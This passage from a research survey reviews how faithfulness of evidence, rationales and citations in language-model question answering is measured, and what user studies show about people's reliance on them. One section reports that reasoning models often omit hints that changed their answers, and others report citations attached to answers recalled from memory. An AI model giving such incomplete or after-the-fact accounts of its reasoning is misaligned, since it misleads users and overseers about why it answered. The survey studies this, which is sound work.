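Accuracy is the same with or without the right evidence, both among the easy questions and among the hard ones. But most of the right evidence belongs to easy questions, so when we combine the two groups, accuracy is 30 points higher on questions with the right evidence than on those without it. Perfect evidence on all 2,000 questions would leave overall accuracy unchanged at 65 percent.

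Difficulty may explain part of the jury's 41-point gap in the same way. If most wrong answers came from a few hard problems, and the model also made more reasoning mistakes on those problems, wrong answers and reasoning mistakes would be correlated across the whole set. Comparing the 64 solutions to each problem would remove this effect, because they all address the same problem.

Difficulty can also hide a link between evidence and answer accuracy, if questions whose evidence is hard to match are easy to answer. PathFid's results are a mild case of this. On bridge questions with many gold sentences, its evidence scores were low but its answer scores were ordinary.

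### Why a correlation doesn't predict the effect of better evidence

A correlation compares questions that have good evidence with other questions that don't. To predict the benefit of better evidence, we need to know what would happen to the answer to the same question if its evidence improved. Besides difficulty, the order in which a system works can make the correlation differ from this benefit. In some of Bohnet and colleagues' systems, a language model answers from memory and a search program then looks for a paragraph that supports the answer. A true answer is probably easier to find support for, so right answers and good evidence could occur together. But a better search program can't change the answer, because the model has already given it.

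A single improvement to a model can also raise both scores directly. Yavuz and colleagues built a second version of PathFid that processes paragraphs in pairs, so it can relate one to the other. Exact evidence rose from 59.3 to 64.9 percent and exact answers from 65.8 to 72.7 percent. Reading the paragraphs together could help with each task separately, so we can't credit the extra seven points of accuracy to the better evidence. Comparing the original PathFid with a version of the same model that wrote only the answer is a closer test of what writing evidence first contributes. The original scored only 1.4 points higher, far less than the difference between its lowest band of evidence F1 and the others might suggest. In *F1 is Not Enough!*, Select and Forget slightly improved evidence on HotpotQA, but answers got worse.

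Wang, Singh and colleagues tested the effect of feedback on the 877 solutions in which the jury had found a defect of at least minor severity. They gave nemotron-3-super the jury's findings and asked it to solve each problem again. In one condition the feedback only identified the faulty steps, and in the other it also described each defect and gave its severity.

| | Right answers among the 877 | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy on all 1,920 |
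|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the retry | 505 (57.6%) | – | – | 80.0% |
| Location of the defects only | 624 (71.2%) | 146 of 372 | 27 of 505 | 86.2% |
| Location, description and severity | 668 (76.2%) | 181 of 372 | 18 of 505 | 88.5% |

If the correlation predicted the effect, removing every defect should have raised accuracy to 98.8 percent, the accuracy of solutions that had none. With full feedback it reached 88.5 percent, less than half of the predicted gain. The retried solutions may still have contained defects, so this isn't a test of perfect reasoning. Some of the gain may also come from the second attempt itself, which would correct some wrong answers without any feedback. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is easier to interpret, because the model had a second attempt in both cases. Describing the defects and their severity added five points on the retried solutions,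 or 2.3 points overall.

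## Tests that alter the stated evidence: whether the answer depends on it

An answer often stays the same when the reasons given for it change. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) gave a language model evidence, a proposed answer and a written rationale altered to include wrong names, dates or places. The model's final answer changed in only 2 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, while its judgement of whether the evidence supported the answer changed in 34 to 55 percent.

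As in the Berlin example, a model can give the same answer and citation whether it used the document or its memory, so scores based on the output alone cannot show whether the answer depends on the document. To find out, researchers have to change the evidence, keep everything else fixed and see whether the answer changes. Oracle and removal tests do this with the gold evidence, while faithfulness tests do it with the evidence that the system itself gives.

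### Deleting the evidence, or everything else

DeYoung and colleagues measure faithfulness in ERASER with two scores. Both use the probability *p* that the model gives to its own answer, whether or not that answer is right:

- comprehensiveness = *p* with the full text − *p* with the rationale deleted
- sufficiency = *p* with the full text − *p* with the rationale alone

High comprehensiveness means the model became less confident without the rationale. Low sufficiency is better, because it means the model was almost as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text.

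Suppose a model gives "Malfunkshun" a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.30 without its selected sentences and 0.85 with only those sentences. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good scores. If the model knew the answer from memory, the probability might stay near 0.90 in all three cases. Sufficiency would then be close to zero, which looks excellent, and only the low comprehensiveness would show that the model didn't need the sentences.

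Both scores are still used, sometimes in a simpler form. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counts how often the prediction changes, so a drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.55 doesn't affect the score if the answer stays the same.

DeYoung and colleagues used the scores to compare ways of ranking words by their importance to a model. One ranking uses attention, the weights the model uses to combine information from different words. Another, LIME, changes the input many times and fits a simple formula to the effects on the prediction. For each ranking, they deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words and averaged the changes in probability. To measure sufficiency, they kept only those words instead of deleting them.

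| Dataset | Ranking | Agreement with human evidence | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| MultiRC | LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| MultiRC | random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| Film reviews | attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
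| FEVER | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| FEVER | random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Within each dataset, the model and its answers are identical, so only the explanation differs. On MultiRC, attention agreed with human evidence better than LIME did, but deleting attention's top words reduced the model's confidence hardly more than deleting random words. Deleting LIME's top words had about six times the effect. LIME has an advantage here because it ranks words by changing the input, much as the test does.

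Faithfulness scores can also contradict each other. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that explanations can score best on one deletion measure and worst on sufficiency. It also describes such measures as unsuitable for natural-language explanations. A written rationale isn't part of the source text, so researchers can't simply delete it from that text.

### Inputs the model has never seen

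Deleting words produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and we test a word's importance by replacing it with a blank marker that never appeared in training. How the model classifies the marker depends largely on the model's design and random starting values, so the importance score partly reflects these rather than what the model learned about the word.

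Earlier critics argued that confidence might fall because the input is strange, not because information is missing. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a particular trained model, the replacement clearly did cause the fall. They worry that people take the score to describe what the model learned from data, when accidents of training also affect it.

Their remedy is to include such inputs in training by pairing every ordinary example with a copy that has the same correct label but most of its words removed at random. This lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to deletions. The remedy only helps if developers are willing to retrain the model they want to explain.

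### Removing facts from HotpotQA

*F1 is Not Enough!* applies the deletion idea to whole sentences with its fact-removal score, FaRM. The test removes up to *k* of the sentences that a model selected as evidence, starting with the one it rated most relevant, and runs the model again. It then does the same with sentences the model didn't select. Let *c*_rel be the share of answers that change in the first case and *c*_irr the share that change in the second:

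FaRM(*k*) = *c*_rel ÷ (1 + *c*_irr)

A perfect score of 1 requires every answer to change when selected sentences disappear and none to change when other sentences do.

The answer-location score, LocA, involves no deletion. It checks where in the text a model found its answer. If *A* is the total number of answers, *I* the number inside the selected sentences and *O* the number outside them, then

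LocA = *I* ÷ (*A* + *O*)

For the shared-encoder baseline, 67.48 percent of answers were inside the selected sentences and 11.55 percent outside, so LocA is 67.48 ÷ (100 + 11.55), or 60.49 percent.

| Score, in percent | Shared encoder | Select and Forget |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed without selected sentences, *c*_rel(4) | 77.06 | 86.05 |
| Answers changed without other sentences, *c*_irr(4) | 16.39 | 13.91 |
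| FaRM(4) | 66.20 | 75.54 |
| Answers inside the selected sentences | 67.48 | 71.68 |
| Answers outside the selected sentences | 11.55 | 1.53 |
| LocA | 60.49 | 70.60 |

Select and Forget, which hides unselected sentences from its answer component, did better on both scores, although its answers were less accurate.

The percentages for the two locations don't add up to 100 because some answers come from article titles, which never count as evidence, and a "yes" or "no" usually has no location. About 27 percent of Select and Forget's answers were in neither location, so it could not have scored above 73.2 percent on LocA. Among answers in either location, 98 percent of Select and Forget's were inside the selected sentences, compared with 85 percent of the baseline's.

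Neither score shows that a model followed the intended reasoning. Both models copy most of their answers from the text, so if we delete sentence 1 of the Malfunkshun example, which contains the name, the answer has to change even if the model had chosen it through a shortcut. An answer may also stay the same because another sentence repeats the fact or because a yes/no guess comes out the same. FaRM is therefore most useful for comparing models on the same questions.

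### Changing only the rationale

Written rationales need a different test. Zhang and Wu studied systems in which a language model proposes an answer with a rationale and a second model call, the verifier, checks both. The verifier returns a final answer and a judgment of whether the evidence supports it. They used 200 questions from MuSiQue, 100 from HotpotQA and 100 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, with DeepSeek models in both roles.

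The evidence and the candidate answer stayed fixed for each question. Only the rationale varied, in five ways:

- no rationale
- the original rationale
- a paraphrase with the same meaning
- an entity swap, which puts in a wrong name, date, place or relation
- an answer conflict, which makes the rationale point to a different answer

For the Malfunkshun question, an entity swap might replace Andrew Wood with Stone Gossard, and an answer conflict might give Pearl Jam as Wood's former band. The verifier would still receive the correct paragraphs and the candidate answer "Malfunkshun".

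| Dataset | Rationale | Answer exact match | Accepted as supported | Answers changed | Support judgements changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | none | 51.5 | 86.5 | 2.0 | 14.0 |
| MuSiQue | original | 52.0 | 85.5 | – | – |
| MuSiQue | paraphrase | 51.5 | 84.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| MuSiQue | entity swap | 48.0 | 46.5 | 6.5 | 41.0 |
| MuSiQue | answer conflict | 48.5 | 45.0 | 12.0 | 42.5 |
| HotpotQA | none | 69.0 | 97.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
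| HotpotQA | original | 68.0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| HotpotQA | paraphrase | 68.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| HotpotQA | entity swap | 68.0 | 66.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| HotpotQA | answer conflict | 62.0 | 65.0 | 9.0 | 35.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | none | 78.0 | 93.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | original | 77.0 | 93.0 | – | – |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | paraphrase | 77.0 | 93.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | entity swap | 66.0 | 42.0 | 15.0 | 55.0 |
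| 2WikiMultiHopQA | answer conflict | 60.0 | 48.0 | 30.0 | 51.0 |

*All figures are percentages. Changes are relative to the original rationale.*

Adding the original rationale raised exact match by half a point on MuSiQue and lowered it by one point on the other two datasets. A conflicting rationale had a larger effect on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where many questions have only a few plausible answers, lowering exact match from 77 to 60 percent.

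Random variation can't explain the changes in support. When Zhang and Wu repeated the original condition with identical inputs, the support judgement changed on only 6 of 400 questions and the answer on 3.

Part of the effect comes from the main prompt, which included an instruction for the verifier to check the rationale. With a "blind" prompt to judge only whether the evidence supported the answer, altered rationales changed 10 to 22 percent of support judgements, while paraphrases changed at most 2.5 percent.

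A more serious objection is that the candidate answer anchored the verifier, which could just repeat it. Zhang and Wu therefore reran the HotpotQA questions without a candidate answer. Entity swaps then changed 13 percent of answers instead of 2 percent, and answer conflicts changed 22 percent instead of 9, so the candidate answer had made the results look more stable. Support judgements still changed far more often, in 60 and 50 percent of cases respectively. The verifier also still had all the evidence, so it could work out most answers without relying on the rationale.

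"Support" also combined two judgements, one about the answer and one about the rationale. On HotpotQA, Zhang and Wu had the verifier rate the answer, the rationale and the whole output separately. After entity swaps, it rated 90 percent of the answers as supported, but only 12 percent of the rationales and 12 percent of the whole outputs. Many of the changes in the main experiment were therefore sensible rejections of a faulty rationale and did not reflect a changed judgement of the answer.

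Human reviewers confirmed that 42 rationales had been properly altered. The verifier still accepted the output in 16 of these cases despite the faulty rationale, and in another 13 it rejected a correct answer because of the rationale.

The results also depend on the verifier. On HotpotQA, altered rationales changed 75 to 77 percent of support judgements when a Qwen model was the verifier and 28 percent when a Claude model was. With DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, they changed only 2 to 8 percent. Zhang and Wu suggest that this model may judge support from the evidence and largely ignore the rationale.

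All these figures measure how much a second model depends on a rationale. We can't determine from this experiment whether the first model relied on that rationale when it proposed the answer.

### Where the figure of 57 percent comes from

When a system adds a citation after the fact, the source may support the claim without having produced it. Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57 percent of citations are of this kind. They tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to write cited answers, on real user questions with five retrieved documents each. Its standard procedure produces an answer without citations before it produces one with them. Their test had three steps:

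1. Take a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor Penguin".
2. Add it to the end of another document, without any facts to support the claim.
3. Ask the question again and see whether the model now cites that document for the phrase.

The new answer repeated the phrase in 63 to 70 percent of cases. When the phrase was in a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases, or 12 percent. The figure was 57 percent for documents the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else.

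The 57 percent comes from a test designed to mislead the model, in the condition where the test worked best, so it does not estimate how many ordinary citations are added after the fact. Khan and Bhuyan's similar test moved the citation for only 9 to 15 percent of claims.

The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have read "Emperor Penguin" in a document that did support it, then attached the citation by matching words, which would be a fault only in the citing step. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model and that their test assumes the added phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. Checking that assumption would require looking inside the model.

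### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, did look inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it simple questions such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that answers the question and once with an irrelevant one. After the answer, the model either opens a square bracket to start a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop.

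They then used activation patching, which copies some of the model's internal values from one run into the other. If the copied values come from the run with the relevant document, and the model becomes more inclined to open a bracket, those values influence the decision to cite:

score = (preference after patching − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

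A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the model's preference for citing.

The citation depended heavily on whether the document and the question contained the same name. The word "Uganda" was in the question in both runs, but changing the model's internal values at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer were not among the most important, though we might expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there.

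van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering. This is still a hypothesis, because they mapped only the components involved in citing and not those that produce the answer.

Another of their results suggests that citing and answering overlap. When they strengthened the citing components on 6,808 HotpotQA questions, the number of responses with a right answer and exactly the right citations rose from 4 to 124, and the share of all responses containing the right answer rose from 55 to 64 percent. If the two processes were entirely separate, the answers should not have changed, unless strengthening the components also made the responses longer and so more likely to include the right words.

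### Changing a date in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly where the answer comes from. They find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages. If it repeats the original value, they count the claim as coming from memory.

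They applied this to 800 questions from ASQA, with five retrieved passages per question.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

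*All figures are percentages.*

The two smallest models often left out citations altogether. The others attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so a reader can't tell from the presence of a citation where a claim came from.

The rates depend on how the test alters the passages. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so "2016" still appeared in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. The main test also moved dates by 18 to 40 years, which can make them implausible. When the dates moved by only two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.3 to 8.5 percent for Qwen2.5-14B.

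A model that repeats the original date may have processed the passage and rejected it rather than ignored it. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence. The test could also overstate how much the original answers depended on the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passages on 191 of them. With unaltered passages, its memory and the text would have matched, so either could have produced the answer.

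The same uncertainty affects deletion tests, because an answer can stay the same after a passage the model used is deleted. Scores based on these deletions were only slightly better than chance at identifying claims that came from the model's memory. Their performance ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Automatic checks of support did even worse, averaging 0.53 across four entailment models, apparently because these models were bad at detecting a wrong date. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the date it stated, so a good checker should have rejected them. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks must fail because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That is true in ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would approve the citation, but it doesn't explain this result, since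 the passages no longer contained the original value.

The examples also show that the faithfulness of a citation doesn't determine whether the answer is true. After the year in the passages had been changed to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited them. This answer is false, though faithful to its source. Asked about *Smokey and the Bandit*, the model gave the correct year, 1977, but its citation was unfaithful because the year in the cited passages had been changed to 1952. With the original passages, a reader could have used the same citation to confirm the year.

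### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

A common test for models that write out their reasoning is to add something that should influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 percent.

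*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

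How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Across the models, the rate was 53.9 percent for users' suggestions and 35.5 percent for consistency hints. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed them. These percentages are approximate because human and automated classifications of acknowledgements can differ. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

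Other tests adapt the ERASER scores to written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures sufficiency by how certain a separate model is of the answer after reading the reasoning. A clear justification could score well even if the original model wrote it after choosing its answer, so the paper also measures whether that model's answer depended on the reasoning. One of those measures, which hides text from the model as it answers, ranked two test models in the reverse of the order the researchers had predicted.

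If a model's reasoning leaves out a hint that changed its answer, the reasoning is an incomplete account of why the model chose that answer. The reasoning may still be correct, since a model could follow a hint to the right option and then write a valid proof that it is right. Readers could learn from the proof or use it to check the answer. But they couldn't tell from the proof that the model might have chosen a wrong option just as readily if the hint had pointed there.

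Hint tests may also understate how faithful reasoning is on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model that can take its answer from a hint doesn't need to reason, whereas one doing a long calculation may have to use the steps it writes.

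## User studies: what people can judge from the evidence shown

Evidence can help readers catch a wrong answer even when it doesn't make the model more accurate. For example, a system may answer "Mother Love Bone" but return sentences that point to "Malfunkshun". In user studies, how often people catch such errors depends on what they are shown. In one 2025 experiment, people rejected 22 percent of a model's wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, 32 percent when it came with links to sources, and 17 percent when it came with a written explanation.

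### Judging the answers of three HotpotQA systems

*F1 is Not Enough!* reports a study in which 40 people judged whether answers to 25 HotpotQA questions were correct. Three groups each saw the output of a different system: the shared-encoder baseline, the same model trained with a penalty for mismatches between answer and evidence, or Select and Forget. A fourth group saw the gold answers and gold sentences. The researchers dropped 12.1 percent of the responses because the participant already knew the answer or responded very quickly or very slowly.

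| | Shared encoder | With mismatch penalty | Select and Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1, all development questions | 63.76 | 63.56 | 59.99 |
| Joint F1, all development questions | 52.51 | 49.66 | 50.71 |
| Correct judgements, compared with the baseline | – | +10.79 | +9.17 |
| Wrong answers accepted, compared with the baseline | – | −6.43 | −9.25 |
| Overestimate of the system's accuracy | 2.93 | 0.87 | −6.40 |

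People judged the two modified systems' answers more accurately than the baseline's, although neither system had a higher answer F1. With Select and Forget, the whole gain in judgement accuracy came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. With the mismatch penalty, people also rejected fewer right answers, by about 4.4 points.

The evidence for these gains is thin, with about ten people per group and no reported significance tests. Working back from the paper's table of correlations also suggests that Select and Forget answered about two more of the 25 questions correctly than the baseline, and the other modified system about one more. People therefore had fewer wrong answers to accept, which may explain part of the improvement. The group with gold annotations judged best, but it saw no wrong answers, so its results don't show whether gold evidence helps people find errors.

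### Joint F1 and user behaviour

HotpotQA's leaderboard ranks systems by Joint F1, which put the three systems in the reverse order of how well people judged their answers. *F1 is Not Enough!* lists Joint F1 among the scores least aligned with user behaviour. The paper's own scores, FaRM and LocA, which measure how closely the answer depends on the stated evidence, were related to the user measures only in desirable ways.

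A ranking of three systems is weak support for either conclusion. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so a score has a one-in-three chance of exactly matching or reversing any given user measure by chance. The paper compared 19 scores with 10 user measures and found 62 exact matches or reversals among the 190 pairs, where about 63 would be expected by chance.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, ran a larger test with 75 crowd workers. They used ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as a system that pairs gold answers with random sentences. Five workers rated each system, on 25 questions each. Joint F1 correlated moderately with how well people thought the evidence explained the system's answer, but most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5.

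Schuff and colleagues also used factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to rise and fall together. It put the automatic answer scores in the same group as people's ratings of correctness, but put joint F1 in a group with the evidence scores and no human ratings. Joint F1's correlation with the human ratings also declined among more recent systems, and for some ratings became negative. The researchers see this as an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less informative once people try to maximize it. The decline could easily have other causes, since the study included only ten real systems spread over several years.

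These are mostly opinions about the evidence, which may not reflect how well people use it. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred one of two decision aids but performed better with the other.

### What F1 rewards and what it punishes

A HotpotQA example illustrates the case against F1 as a measure of explanation without relying on these rankings. The question asks for the area of the desert that the town of Ghanzi is in the middle of. One of the two gold sentences places Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert, and the other gives the desert's area as 900,000 square kilometres. A system answered correctly but returned only the first gold sentence, along with an irrelevant one about Ghanzi. A reader can learn from this evidence which desert to look up but can't check the number, and the system's evidence F1 and joint F1 are both 0.5.

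*F1 is Not Enough!* argues that F1 can also give a low score to a helpful explanation. Suppose a system gives the area of Ghanzi instead and returns only the sentence that states it. The answer and the evidence both score zero, but the evidence accurately shows where the mistake came from, and a reader can see at once that the figure describes a town.

These examples are a good reason not to use F1 to measure how helpful an explanation is, but researchers still need annotated evidence to test whether a system can locate a source that supports the correct answer. LocA alone does not show this, because a system that always copied a name from an irrelevant sentence and returned that sentence would have a perfect LocA score without answering any question correctly.

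Human judges can't fully replace the annotations. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites Rashkin and colleagues as showing that people can reliably judge whether a source supports a statement. But a judge who sees only the system's answer and its source may not know that another passage supports a different answer. Schuff and colleagues recommend using human ratings alongside several automatic scores, each checked against human judgement.

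### Explanations and sources for wrong answers

An honest explanation of a wrong answer is useful only if readers notice what is wrong with it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. For each of eight factual questions, participants read a response from a fictional language model called Theta, then chose between two possible answers. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its responses included a written explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

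| Shown with the answer | People right when Theta was right | People right when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Rated justification when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 | 5.44 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But even sources made people more confident in their own answers when Theta was wrong, and gave them a better opinion of its justification.

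People missed most of the errors in every condition, partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, unlike some links that language models provide.

The best display depends on how often the model is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised users' accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. At those rates, users would get more answers right with sources and an explanation than with sources alone if the model were right more than about 57 percent of the time, but they would also accept more of its errors.

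Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People rejected the wrong answer in 30.3 percent of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and in 16.7 percent when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred only on certain questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

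Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't open any. This difference may overstate the benefit of opening a source, because people who click on links may be more careful in general.

### Highlighting the facts an answer uses

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to mark key facts in a question and the places in their reasoning that used those facts. This raised the models' accuracy by an average of 2.6 points on five question-answering and reading tests. The researchers then studied whether the marks, shown as coloured highlights, also helped people check the answers.

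Sixty-three students each judged ten responses to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per response. Half of the responses in the pool were wrong. One group saw the responses with highlights, and the other saw the same responses without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per response | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
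| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With the highlights, people were faster and more willing to accept an answer, and as a result missed many more errors. Results varied widely between participants, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. At these rates, highlights would improve people's overall judgement only if the model was right more than about 75 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues expect a net benefit on real datasets because models are usually right, but a reader checking for errors would do better without the highlights.

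This is almost the reverse of the 2020 HotpotQA study's result, where a closer connection between answer and evidence helped people reject wrong answers. In that study the evidence came from a separate source text, and readers could suspect an error when a sentence was missing or irrelevant. The highlights only link a model's reasoning to facts in the question, and a wrong calculation can use the right facts.

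### Trust in unopened citations

Citations can raise trust without helping people find errors. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them. The effect was the same whether the links were valid, broken or made up. People shown links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so the links did encourage some checking. The study didn't test whether people could identify false statements.

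In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Its answers had zero, one or five citations, and some of the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. The study counted citations as checked if a participant hovered over one to see its web address, which happened on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers. Participants trusted those 193 answers less, but the study can't show whether checking reduced their trust or doubt led them to check.

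Lower trust doesn't necessarily change what people do either. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a display that splits an answer into claims, matches each claim with evidence from scientific papers, and lists relevant claims the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited text written by a language model, once with this display and once with ordinary citations. Their average trust in the model was lower with the new display (3.68 versus 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they kept about as much of the model's text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that time pressure and the effort of learning the display left little attention for editing. They measured how much of the text people changed, but not whether the changes corrected errors.

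### Making the evidence easier to check

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, distinguishes features that make an answer easier to verify from features that make it look more authoritative. A link can do either, depending on whether the reader opens it. A written explanation mostly makes the answer look more authoritative, because it repeats the model's answer and gives the reader nothing independent to compare it with.

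*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of checking answers that a model had extracted from documents, using data with known errors. People had the full document, a tool that retrieved relevant passages, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They were about as accurate with the retrieved passages as with the full document, and they worked faster. The explanations also sped them up, but they relied on the explanations too much and were less accurate.

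People may also read evidence more often if they don't have to leave the page. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants could reveal two evidence passages beside the model's verdict. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which summarizes the same experiment, 64 percent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three opened none. In Kim and colleagues' study, where participants had to follow links to other websites to see the evidence, 61 percent never opened one. The gap is large, although the tasks were different and people who agree to check facts probably expect to read evidence.

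*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that lead directly to the relevant data in two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, where every claim was correct, people tended to rate claims with citations as more accurate than claims with no explanation. In the second, which included deliberate errors, people tended to rate wrong claims as less accurate when the claims had citations.

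Professional knowledge may not be enough to protect people from evidence that only looks relevant. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found signs that doctors who saw citations relied on them instead of scrutinizing the model's recommendation, even when it was wrong. The researchers describe their estimates of harmful reliance as imprecise because wrong recommendations were uncommon and they didn't vary the quality of the citations experimentally.
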